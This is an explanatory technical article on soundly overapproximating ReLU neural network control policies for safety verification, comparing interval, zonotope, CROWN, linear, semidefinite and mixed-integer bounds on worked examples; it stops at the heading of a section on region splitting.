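# Overapproximating neural network policies for verification: adaptive refinement and its cost

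## What an overapproximated policy is and how looseness is measured

A policy is a function that takes the state of a system and returns an action. For an aircraft, the state might be its altitude and vertical speed, and the action might be an instruction to climb. Engineers now often train neural networks to serve as policies, partly because a network is compact. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) reports that replacing the large lookup table in one aircraft collision avoidance system with a network cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. But nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in every state. Neural network verification is the field that tries to prove this mathematically. Exact answers usually take too much computation, so most of its methods work with an overapproximation, which is a set guaranteed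 to contain every output the policy can produce, and possibly others.

Most policies in this literature are ReLU networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer usually does not apply ReLU.

A safety property for a policy f consists of a region X of states and a set C of acceptable outputs. It holds if f(x) lies in C for every x in X. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several such properties for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. (Sydney Katz led the 2021 paper.) One property was that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. Here X is the set of all such encounters, and C contains every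 advisory except "clear of conflict".

We can test the property by simulation, drawing many states from X and running the policy on each. A single bad output proves the property false, but even a million good outputs don't prove it true, because X is a continuum and the bad states may form a thin sliver between the samples. Checking every state that a computer can represent is also infeasible. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) took an image of a handwritten digit and allowed 84 of its pixels to brighten slightly, which gives more than 10^1154 different images with 64-bit numbers. Plots can mislead because they also rely on samples. Sydney Katz and colleagues show a map of a collision avoidance policy with a solid-looking patch of "climb" advisories, and warn that the plotting program evaluated only finitely many points in it. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*,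 Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) accordingly distinguish verification from falsification, the search for a violating input, which is good at finding bugs but guarantees nothing when it finds none.

### What "proved" and "undecided" mean

f(X) is the set of all outputs the policy produces on X. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) formulates the safety property as f(X) ⊆ C. The verifier doesn't have f(X) itself, so it computes a larger set Y that contains f(X) and checks whether Y ⊆ C. If so, then f(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ C, and the property holds. This is true however much larger Y is than f(X), so a loose bound proves the property as well as an exact one, provided it fits inside C.

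A method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, which here means that Y must always contain f(X). Soundness is convenient to build because bounds can be chained. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) explains that if each layer has a bound containing everything the layer can output, chaining these bounds gives one for the whole network. However, Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, describe formal analysis as guaranteeing correctness with respect to a model of the system and a specification, so a proof may not hold for the real aircraft if the model of it is wrong.

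Now suppose Y extends outside C. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden neurons might output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. For x between −1 and 1, the true outputs fill the interval [0, 1]. A simple verifier bounds the neurons one at a time. Each can take any value from 0 to 1, so the verifier's bound on their sum is [0, 2]. The upper half of that interval is an artefact, because the two neurons are never both positive.

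Consider what happens with different safety limits:

- If the output must stay below 2.5, the verifier proves it.
- If the output must stay below 1.5, the bound reaches past the limit and the verdict is "undecided", although the property is true.
- If the output must stay below 0.5, the verdict is "undecided" again, and this time the property is false (x = 1 gives an output of 1).

So a safe policy and an unsafe one can both get the verdict "undecided", and an engineer who reads it as "probably unsafe" or "probably fine" is guessing. To change the verdict to "violated", someone has to find a state in X, run the real policy on it and see a bad output. If Y lies entirely outside C, any state in X will do. Singh and colleagues call verifiers of this kind incomplete. They can fail to prove a true property, but any property they do prove holds.

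### Why verifiers settle for bounds

For ReLU networks, an exact answer is possible in principle. Each neuron is either active, passing its sum through, or inactive, giving zero. Once every neuron's status is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation technique, can find a violation or rule one out. But n neurons have up to 2^n combinations of statuses, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so it has up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues could still verify properties of these networks because their algorithm can often ignore many of the neurons, but they expected it to perform poorly in the worst case.

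They had a reason to expect it, because they argued in the same paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time, and such a method would prove P = NP. Their conclusion was right, but the proof had gaps, which *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired.

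One gap was in the "check quickly" half. The original proof relied on guessing a violating input and running the network on it, but didn't show that a violating input with reasonably few digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each neuron is active or inactive, then use linear programming to check whether any violating input fits that guess. The other gap was in the hardness half, which translates 3-SAT (the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that a list of three-part conditions all hold) into a network. The network has to detect whether its real-valued inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and the original component also accepted other values. The replacement computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and at 1. This is the small network from above with a shift, so even a component that simple is enough to encode a logic problem as a question about a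 policy.

Simplifying the network doesn't make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that it is NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, even when the regions are boxes. However, a fixed cap on the number of ReLU neurons makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. These results are about finding a violation. A safety engineer wants to prove that there is none, which is the complementary problem, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

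A control loop makes the problem harder because it applies the policy repeatedly. Bournez and colleagues study a network whose output becomes its own next input. Whether such a network can reach a given set, with no limit on the number of steps, is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. These are all worst-case results, and a particular controller may be much easier to verify. But they explain why researchers compute bounds rather than wait for a fast exact method.

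### Bounds for continuous and discrete actions

The form of the bound depends on the kind of action. If the action is a number or a vector of numbers, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, the overapproximation is a set of action values with a simple shape, such as an interval or a box. For a given region of states, the verifier might compute that the steering angle lies between −2 and 5 degrees. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, points out that pairing every state in the region with both extreme actions is far too pessimistic, since the policy would hardly ever apply both at the same state. Some verifiers avoid some of this pessimism by keeping upper and lower bounds that vary with the state.

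A policy with discrete actions chooses from a finite set. The collision avoidance networks of Sydney Katz and colleagues, for example, compute a value for each of nine advisories, and the advisory with the highest value is chosen. Over a region of states, the bound on such a policy is a list of the actions it could choose somewhere in the region, and intervals for the values are only an intermediate result. The state space is divided into boxes, called cells, and the overapproximated policy is the function that takes a cell and returns its list. In the running example, an agent moves about a square with a pit in the middle and can go up, down, left or right. In the bottom left cell, the policy chooses "right" in some states and "up" in others, so the list has both.

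The analysis then assumes that the policy could take any action on the list at any point in the cell. This can make the analysis loose even when the list is perfectly accurate. For example, if the policy chooses "up" in only one percent of the cell, the verifier must still allow for "up" in the whole cell. If the list has only one action, the bound on the policy is exact, however large the cell is.

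### Measuring looseness

Looseness is how much larger the overapproximation is than the true set. The literature calls it overapproximation error, or conservatism.

For a single continuous output, the simplest measure of looseness is the width of the interval, the upper bound minus the lower bound. In the small network above, the computed width is 2 and the true width is 1. Width is most useful for comparing two sound methods on the same region, because the narrower interval is better and the comparison doesn't require knowing the true set.

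For several outputs or sets of states, people compare volumes. Sidrane and Tumova divide the size of the overapproximation by the size of the true set, so a perfect bound scores 1. Everett subtracts 1 from a similar ratio, so a perfect bound scores 0. This difference is easy to miss when comparing figures across papers. Volume ratios also grow with dimension. A box 10% too long on every side has a ratio of 1.21 in two dimensions and 1.77 in six, even though the bound on each variable is just as good.

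Nobody can compute the true set, so in practice the denominator comes from simulation. Sidrane and Tumova draw 1,000,000 samples and take the smallest box that contains them, and Everett also draws a box around sampled points. A reported ratio is therefore an estimate, and it can be off in either direction. The samples may miss the extreme points of the true set, which makes the denominator too small and the bound look looser than it is. If the true set is curved or has a hole in it, a box around it contains a lot of empty space, which makes the denominator too big and the bound look tighter than it is. These errors don't affect soundness, because the proof doesn't use the samples.

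For discrete actions, Sydney Katz and colleagues measure the volume of the state space occupied by cells with more than one possible action, which can be expressed as a share of the total volume. This can be calculated from the verifier's output alone, without samples. The share won't normally reach zero, because some cell will usually straddle the boundary where the policy switches from one action to another. It also counts all states equally, whether the aircraft are miles apart or about to collide, so a small share doesn't guarantee a useful safety result.

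### Where the method comes from, and how to tighten a bound

The idea of proving things about a larger but simpler set comes from abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. An analyser starts with a description of all the inputs, such as "this variable lies between 0 and 10", and updates it at each instruction so that it still covers every possible value. This avoids running the program on every input. Gehr and colleagues applied this to neural networks by treating each layer as an instruction, and they could analyse networks of up to 53,000 neurons.

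One of their small examples shows how much the choice of description matters. It uses the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the function that sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). The property to prove is that the first output is at least −2, which is true because its smallest value at the four points is −1. A box around the points lets x₁ range from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3, so the first output could be as low as −3 and the verdict is "undecided". The tightest polygon around the points gives a lower bound of −1, which proves the property. The polygon takes more work to store and to push through each layer, and the difference in work grows with the number of dimensions.

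There are two ways to tighten a bound. One is to use a better relaxation, a simpler stand-in for the network's nonlinear parts that fits them more closely. The other is to divide the region into smaller ones, bound each separately, and take the union. Either method makes the bound for the |x| network exact. A relaxation that accounts for both neurons depending on the same x gives the exact interval [0, 1]. Splitting the region at zero gives the same interval, because one of the two neurons is then inactive in each half.

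Both take time. Everett reports an experiment on a double integrator, a textbook system whose state is a position and a velocity, with a policy of just ten hidden neurons. The table compares two relaxations, each applied to the whole region of starting states and to the same region cut into 16 cells. The error is the area ratio minus 1, and it gets so large partly because looseness accumulates over several control steps.

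| Relaxation | Regions | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Linear | 16 | 0.263 | 34 |
| Semidefinite (tighter) | 1 | 42.57 | 207 |
| Semidefinite (tighter) | 16 | 670.26 | 12 |

Splitting the region was clearly more efficient here. It took about 15 times as long and reduced the error by a factor of nearly 50, while the tighter relaxation took about 2,500 times as long and reduced it by a factor of less than 8. But halving every dimension of an n-dimensional region produces 2^n pieces, which is only 4 for this system's two state variables but more than a million for a policy with 20 inputs.

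## Bounding the policy's output over one region of states

Whether or not a verifier splits a region, it needs a method for bounding the policy over each piece. The methods differ mainly in how they handle ReLU. This section applies each of them to the same small policy, which has one input and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The policy's output is 0 when x is below 0, equals x from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 0.5 above that, because the two neurons then grow at the same rate. The region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, so the true range is [0, 0.5]. Both neurons are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be negative or positive within the region. A stable neuron is easy to handle because it is always active or always inactive there.

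### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method keeps one lower and one upper bound for each neuron. Suppose a layer's outputs v lie between l and u, and the next layer computes Wv + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give the bounds on the result as

W(l + u)/2 ± |W|(u − l)/2 + b,

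where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The first term is the value at the middle of the box, and the second is the furthest the result can move from there. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends.

In the example, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the intervals gives [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1], which is three times as wide as the true range. The output can't actually be −0.5, because the first neuron gives 0 only when x ≤ 0 and the second gives 0.5 only when x = 1.

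Each layer takes two matrix multiplications, so for m layers of n neurons the work grows as mn². This is about twice the computation needed to run the policy once.

### Zonotopes

Interval arithmetic loses the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. A zonotope keeps some of this information. It is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. When two neurons share a coefficient, changing it changes both their values. Applying weighted sums to a zonotope gives exactly another zonotope, so only ReLU loosens the bounds.

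If an unstable neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output lies below the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

It also lies above the parallel line through the origin, uz/(u − l). *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that zonotope methods amount to using this pair of parallel lines. A new coefficient ε, also between −1 and 1, gives the position between the two lines.

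The first neuron's input runs from −1 to 1, so its lines are 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. The second neuron's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so its lines are 0.25x − 0.125 and 0.25x + 0.25. This gives:

- ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε₁
- ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.25x + 0.0625 + 0.1875ε₂
- f(x) = 0.25x + 0.1875 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.1875ε₂

Since x, ε₁ and ε₂ all lie between −1 and 1, f(x) is within 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.6875 of 0.1875. The bound is [−0.5, 0.875], slightly tighter than the interval bound.

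The zonotope isn't always tighter than interval arithmetic. For the first neuron alone, the zonotope gives [−0.5, 1] and interval arithmetic gives [0, 1]. A verifier can compute both and keep their intersection, because the true range lies inside each.

Each unstable neuron adds a coefficient to every neuron in later layers. By layer k, each of the n neurons can have about kn coefficients, and multiplying them by the weights takes about kn³ operations. The total over m layers is on the order of m²n³. Zonotopes remain popular despite this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two entrants built on them, CORA and PyRAT.

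### Linear bounds propagated backwards

The two lines around a neuron don't need to be parallel. The upper line above is the best possible, but any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z). CROWN, the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, makes use of this freedom. To find a lower bound on the policy's output, it works from the output back to the state:

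1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its upper line.
3. Each line depends on the neuron's input, which is a weighted sum of the layer before. Substitute these sums and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the state variables remain, then minimise the resulting linear function over the region. For a box this just means setting each variable to one of its two ends.

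The upper bound works the same way with the lines swapped.

Suppose both lower slopes in the example are set to 0. For the lower bound, we replace the first neuron with 0 and the second with 0.25x + 0.25. This gives f(x) ≥ −0.25x − 0.25, which has its minimum of −0.5 at x = 1. For the upper bound, we replace the first neuron with 0.5x + 0.5 and the second with 0. This gives f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which has its maximum of 1 at x = 1. The resulting interval, [−0.5, 1], is the same as the one from interval arithmetic and worse than the zonotope's.

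CROWN usually chooses the slopes adaptively, setting α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU graph. Here the first neuron gets slope 1 and the second gets slope 0, so the lower bound becomes x − (0.25x + 0.25) = 0.75x − 0.25, which is −1 at x = −1. The overall bound is then [−1, 1], worse than interval arithmetic. The two slopes tie for the first neuron, but extending the region slightly to the right would give almost the same answer. The bound is poor because the rule chooses each neuron's slope separately, and the smallest area for one neuron needn't give the best bound on the output.

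Huan Zhang and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines, on large image classifiers. They measured how large a change to an image each method could prove harmless. The adaptive rule raised this by 19% to 26% on average, but took about twice as long.

The upper line depends on l and u, so the verifier must bound the input of every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. CROWN does this by running the same backward procedure from each neuron in turn, so its running time also grows as m²n³. Even so, it took only about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons, and most control policies are far smaller.

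CROWN also handles smooth functions such as tanh, which engineers sometimes use to keep an action within limits. Where tanh curves upwards, the chord between the ends of the input range gives an upper bound and any tangent gives a lower bound. The chord becomes the lower bound and the tangent the upper bound where tanh curves downwards. If the range includes both parts, CROWN uses two tangents, each passing through one end of the curve. Huan Zhang and colleagues report that this takes about 20% more computing time than ReLU.

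### Optimising the slopes

Instead of fixing the slopes by a rule, the verifier can search for the ones that give the best bound on the output. In the example, leave both slopes free. The lower bound on f(x) is α₁x − (0.25x + 0.25), or

(α₁ − 0.25)x − 0.25.

Its smallest value on the region is −|α₁ − 0.25| − 0.25. The best choice is α₁ = 0.25, which gives −0.25. The upper bound is (0.5x + 0.5) − α₂(x − 0.5), or

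(0.5 − α₂)x + 0.5 + 0.5α₂.

Its largest value is |0.5 − α₂| + 0.5 + 0.5α₂. The best choice is α₂ = 0.5, which gives 0.75. In both cases, the best slope makes x cancel.

So the bound is [−0.25, 0.75], two thirds as wide as the interval bound. This proves that the output never falls below −0.3, a property that all of the earlier methods leave undecided.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this for whole networks, using a method now known as α-CROWN. It treats all the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. Gradient descent may not find the best slopes, but the result is still sound because every choice between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. The verifier can therefore stop after any step. Each step takes about as much computation as a few runs of CROWN and runs very quickly on graphics processors.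 Xu and colleagues report that the process can be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program, the method described next.

### Linear programs and star sets

CROWN has to choose one lower line for each neuron. A linear program can use several at once. For an unstable neuron with input z and output a, it imposes three constraints:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together, the constraints for a neuron describe a triangle that contains the ReLU graph. A solver then finds the smallest and largest outputs that satisfy the constraints for all the neurons.

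In the example, the smallest output occurs at x = 0, where the first neuron can output 0 and the second can output as much as 0.25 instead of its true 0. The largest output occurs at x = 0.5, where the first neuron can output 0.75 instead of its true 0.5 and the second can output 0. The bounds on the output are again [−0.25, 0.75].

α-CROWN agrees with the linear program because of duality. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same best value under mild conditions. Salman and colleagues show that choosing the slopes corresponds to choosing values for the variables in the dual. So with the same bounds l and u on the hidden neurons, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's bound.

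Optimised slopes can give tighter bounds than the linear program. A linear program needs fixed values of l and u, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. In α-CROWN, the slopes in early layers also affect the bounds on later neurons, so the gradient steps tighten those neurons' triangles too. Xu and colleagues plot an example in which α-CROWN's bounds start much looser than the linear program's but soon become tighter. A new linear program built with the improved hidden bounds then gave slightly tighter bounds than α-CROWN. This effect can't occur for the saturating policy, because it has only one hidden layer and the bounds on its neurons' inputs are already exact.

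A star set organises these constraints by writing a region as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, like a zonotope. Its coefficients can satisfy any list of linear constraints, whereas a zonotope only limits each one to between −1 and 1. The verifier can apply a weighted sum to a star set without approximation. At an unstable neuron, it can either add a new coefficient with the three triangle constraints or split the star at z = 0 and process each half separately. Splitting is exact but can double the number of stars at every unstable neuron. The tools nnenum and NNV, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, both use star sets.

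Each linear program takes polynomial time in the number of neurons, but the method is slow because it solves many of them. The tightest version solves two for every hidden neuron to find l and u before it bounds the output.

### The convex relaxation barrier

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of one ReLU neuron over a given input interval. So no method that replaces each neuron separately with a convex set can give tighter bounds than the triangles do with the same input intervals. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also prove that taking the dual of the original problem without relaxing it first has the same limit.

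To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, they solved the tightest linear programs for a range of image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. In one test, the network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and classified handwritten digits. The researchers wanted to know how many images an attacker could make the network misclassify by changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

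| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient-guided attack | found errors for 15.9% of images |
| Exact solver, one-hour limit | proved that the share is between 16.3% and 34.4% |
| Tightest linear programs | could not rule out errors for 61.6% |
| Fast linear bounds | could not rule out errors for 71.3% |

So for at least 27% of the images, the network was provably safe but even the best neuron-by-neuron relaxation could not show it. The extra computation closed only a small part of the gap. The gap was much smaller for a network of the same size that had been trained to have tight linear bounds, where the true figure was 14.5% and the linear programs gave 17.2%. The barrier is therefore much less of a problem if the designer can choose how to train the policy.

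Salman and colleagues name three sources of the looseness. Each triangle is computed from its own neuron's interval, which ignores how neurons in the same layer vary together. Loose bounds in early layers make the triangles in later layers larger. Every unstable neuron also adds some looseness. The gap between the triangle's upper line and the ReLU graph is largest at z = 0, where it equals u|l|/(u − l). This is 0.5 for the first neuron in the example and 0.375 for the second. Doubling both l and u doubles the gap, which is one reason for Everett's observation that relaxations become looser as the region grows.

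### The same policy with different weights

Looseness also depends on how the network computes its function. The saturating policy can be written another way:

f(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

This gives the same output for every x, but interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, now gives the exact range. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so 0.5 − ReLU(x) lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The outer ReLU turns this into [0, 0.5], and subtracting that from 0.5 gives [0, 0.5].

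Baader and colleagues use this construction as a building block. They ask which functions have at least one ReLU network for which a given relaxation is exact on every box of inputs. For piecewise linear functions of one input, they find:

- Interval arithmetic can be exact for every function that only rises or only falls. It can't be for |x|, as earlier work had shown.
- Linear bounds and triangles can also be exact for every convex function, including |x|. With triangles, the natural one-layer network works whichever way its neurons face. With a lower slope fixed at 0, only one arrangement does.
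- A relaxation that treats all the neurons in a layer jointly can be exact for every such function.

With two inputs, neuron-by-neuron relaxation can give a loose bound even for very simple functions. For example, a network controller can apply the larger of two braking demands, x and y, by computing max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). If both demands lie between 0 and 1, the upper line for the neuron is 0.5(x − y + 1), so the upper bound on the output is 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5. At x = y = 1 this bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1.

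Different weights can't fix this, because Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) in a way that makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box. Near some point on the line x = y, every neuron in such a network either is stable or switches exactly on that line. They show that a single ReLU plus a linear term can then replace the whole network without loosening the bounds, and the calculation above rules out that simpler network. The result is surprising because max(x, y) is easy to bound directly. It rises with both inputs, so its extremes are at two corners of the box.

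The theorem rules out exact bounds, but close bounds are still possible. Baader and colleagues note earlier work showing that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that even its interval bounds are within that error. But nothing in ordinary training favors such a network.

### Bounding several neurons together

One way to overcome the barrier is to relax several neurons jointly. In the example, the triple (x, ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 0.5)) traces a path of three straight segments with corners (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5). The smallest convex set containing the path has the same four corners, and a linear function on this set takes its extreme values at them. The output is the second coordinate minus the third, which equals 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 at the corners. The joint relaxation therefore gives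 the exact range [0, 0.5].

The number of constraints needed to describe a joint set can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in it, so practical methods work with small groups. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents an alternative that needs less computation. It relaxes one neuron at a time, but as a function of all the neuron's inputs instead of only their weighted sum. This relaxation is tighter than the triangle for neurons with several inputs, and a fast version of the method outperformed the best possible triangle-based method in the paper's tests. It would not help with the saturating policy, because each neuron there has only one input.

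Even joint relaxation has a limit. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study the ideal version, which uses the tightest convex set for every entire layer. They give a small network for which it is still loose. The network's two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and its first ReLU layer computes

- u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
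- u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The pairs (u₁, u₂) that can occur form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The smallest output on this set is 1. But any convex set that contains both spike tips also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0, so the verifier can't prove any lower bound above 0.

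Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large for other networks, and that the problem persists when the relaxation covers any fixed number of consecutive layers jointly. One remedy is to add carefully designed neurons to the network without changing the function it computes, which can make the joint relaxation exact. The other is to split the input region into suitable convex pieces, which takes fewer pieces than neuron-by-neuron relaxation would need.

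### Semidefinite programs

Semidefinite programs instead describe ReLU with products of variables. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out the standard steps. The equation a = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The last condition forces a to be 0 or z.

The verifier then collects the number 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs in a vector v, and forms the matrix P of all their pairwise products. The ReLU conditions are linear in the entries of P, but the requirement that P be a matrix of such products, and therefore have rank one, is difficult to handle. The relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that P is positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted sum of the entries of v, when calculated from P, cannot be negative.

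This can capture relationships between neurons that triangles miss, but in the example it doesn't help. Write a₁ and a₂ for the outputs of the two neurons, and include the usual limits on each neuron's range. The following values satisfy every constraint:

- x = 0, a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.25
- 1 for the entry x², 0.25 for xa₂ and 0.125 for a₂²
- 0 for all products with a₁

The output is a₁ − a₂ = −0.25. A similar point gives 0.75, and the full bound is [−0.25, 0.75], which is no tighter than the linear program's bound.

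The missing constraint is that (a₁ − x)a₂ can't be negative. Neither factor can be negative, because a₁ = ReLU(x) is at least x and a₂ is at least 0. But the matrix entries give the product as a₁a₂ − xa₂ = 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

The doubly non-negative relaxation adds the missing rule. It splits each neuron's input into a positive part a and a negative part a − z, and requires every product of these parts to be at least 0. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, developed a faster way of solving it. For the saturating policy, two of the new constraints are enough:

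- a₁(a₂ − x + 0.5) ≥ 0. Since a₁x = a₁², this means a₁a₂ ≥ a₁² − 0.5a₁.
- a₂(a₁ − x) ≥ 0. Since a₂x = a₂² + 0.5a₂, this means a₁a₂ ≥ a₂² + 0.5a₂.

Adding them and rearranging gives (a₁ − a₂)² ≤ 0.5(a₁ − a₂), where the left side stands for a combination of matrix entries. Because the matrix is positive semidefinite, this combination is at least the true square of a₁ − a₂. The output D = a₁ − a₂ therefore satisfies D² ≤ 0.5D, so D lies between 0 and 0.5, and this bound is exact.

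Hanna Zhang and colleagues tested the relaxation on small networks with random weights, and it matched the exact answer in all but two cases. The ordinary semidefinite bounds loosened steadily as the networks became wider or deeper. It is still unknown whether the new relaxation is as tight for larger, trained networks.

The main obstacle for both is the time and memory they need. The matrix has a row for every neuron, so its number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the time for each step of a standard solver grows with the cube. According to *SDP-CROWN* (2025), existing semidefinite methods cannot handle even medium-sized models. In a scaling test by Hanna Zhang and colleagues, the standard solver ran out of memory on the doubly non-negative relaxation once the network reached 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each.

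Their method replaces the large matrix with the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose, so the number of variables grows in proportion to the network's size. However, the smaller problem is no longer convex, and a solver can get stuck at a local minimum. If a search for the smallest output stops too early, the value it returns may be higher than the true minimum, so it isn't a sound lower bound. (With α-CROWN, stopping early only makes the bound looser.) The method therefore needs a certificate that the solution is the global optimum. Across different network shapes, it reached and certified the optimum in 84% to 100% of cases. But finding the certificate currently means solving another semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete procedure isn't yet fast.

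Other researchers are trying to get similar tightness with less computation. *SDP-CROWN*, for example, builds semidefinite ideas into bound propagation. A semidefinite program can also be tightened further by adding products of more than two variables, which gives a hierarchy of relaxations. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) proves that the second level is exact for some networks with one hidden layer. One condition is that each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other.

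### Exact bounds with mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent ReLU exactly. For each unstable neuron, the verifier adds a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, and imposes four constraints:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ uδ
- a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force a = 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force a = z. Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again, so the constraints are tighter than the triangle only because δ must be 0 or 1.

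The example has two switches and four combinations:

| First neuron | Second neuron | States | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | x |
| on | on | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.5 |
| off | on | none | – |

The union of the outputs is [0, 0.5]. The number of combinations can double with every unstable neuron, but solvers can use branch and bound to discard whole groups of them with bounds that are quick to compute. Tight bounds on the hidden neurons help a lot because they make more neurons stable, which removes their switches. For smaller networks, the α,β-CROWN tool runs α-CROWN first, then passes the tightened bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

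The table compares all the methods on the saturating policy in its original form. The last column shows roughly how the work grows for a network with m layers of n neurons.

| Method | Bound | Width | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.5, 1] | 1.5 | mn² |
| Zonotope | [−0.5, 0.875] | 1.375 | m²n³ |
| CROWN, lower slopes 0 | [−0.5, 1] | 1.5 | m²n³ |
| CROWN, adaptive slopes | [−1, 1] | 2 | m²n³ |
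| α-CROWN | [−0.25, 0.75] | 1 | m²n³ per gradient step |
| Linear program or star set | [−0.25, 0.75] | 1 | polynomial, with up to 2mn programs |
| Semidefinite program | [−0.25, 0.75] | 1 | (mn)³ or more per solver step |
| Whole layer jointly | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | exponential in n at worst |
| Doubly non-negative | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | (mn)³ or more per solver step |
| Mixed-integer program | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | exponential in unstable neurons at worst |

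A verifier can use methods from more than one row. NNV, for example, first runs simulations to look for a violation. If it finds none, it tries a loose star-set relaxation, then a tighter one, and uses the exact method only for properties that are still undecided.

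## Choosing where and when to split a region

The best of the fast methods bounded the saturating policy's output by [−0.25, 0.75], although its true range is [0, 0.5]. Splitting the region at x = 0 gives the exact range. On the left half, both neurons are inactive, so the output is 0. On the right half, the first neuron is active and outputs x, and only the second is unstable. The second neuron's upper line is now 0.5x, so the policy's output is at least x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative. If its lower line has slope 1, the policy's output is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

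Any cut from 0 to 0.5 works, because each side then has at most one unstable neuron. But a real policy can have hundreds of neurons that switch at different points, so a verifier has to search for good cuts.

### The splitting loop

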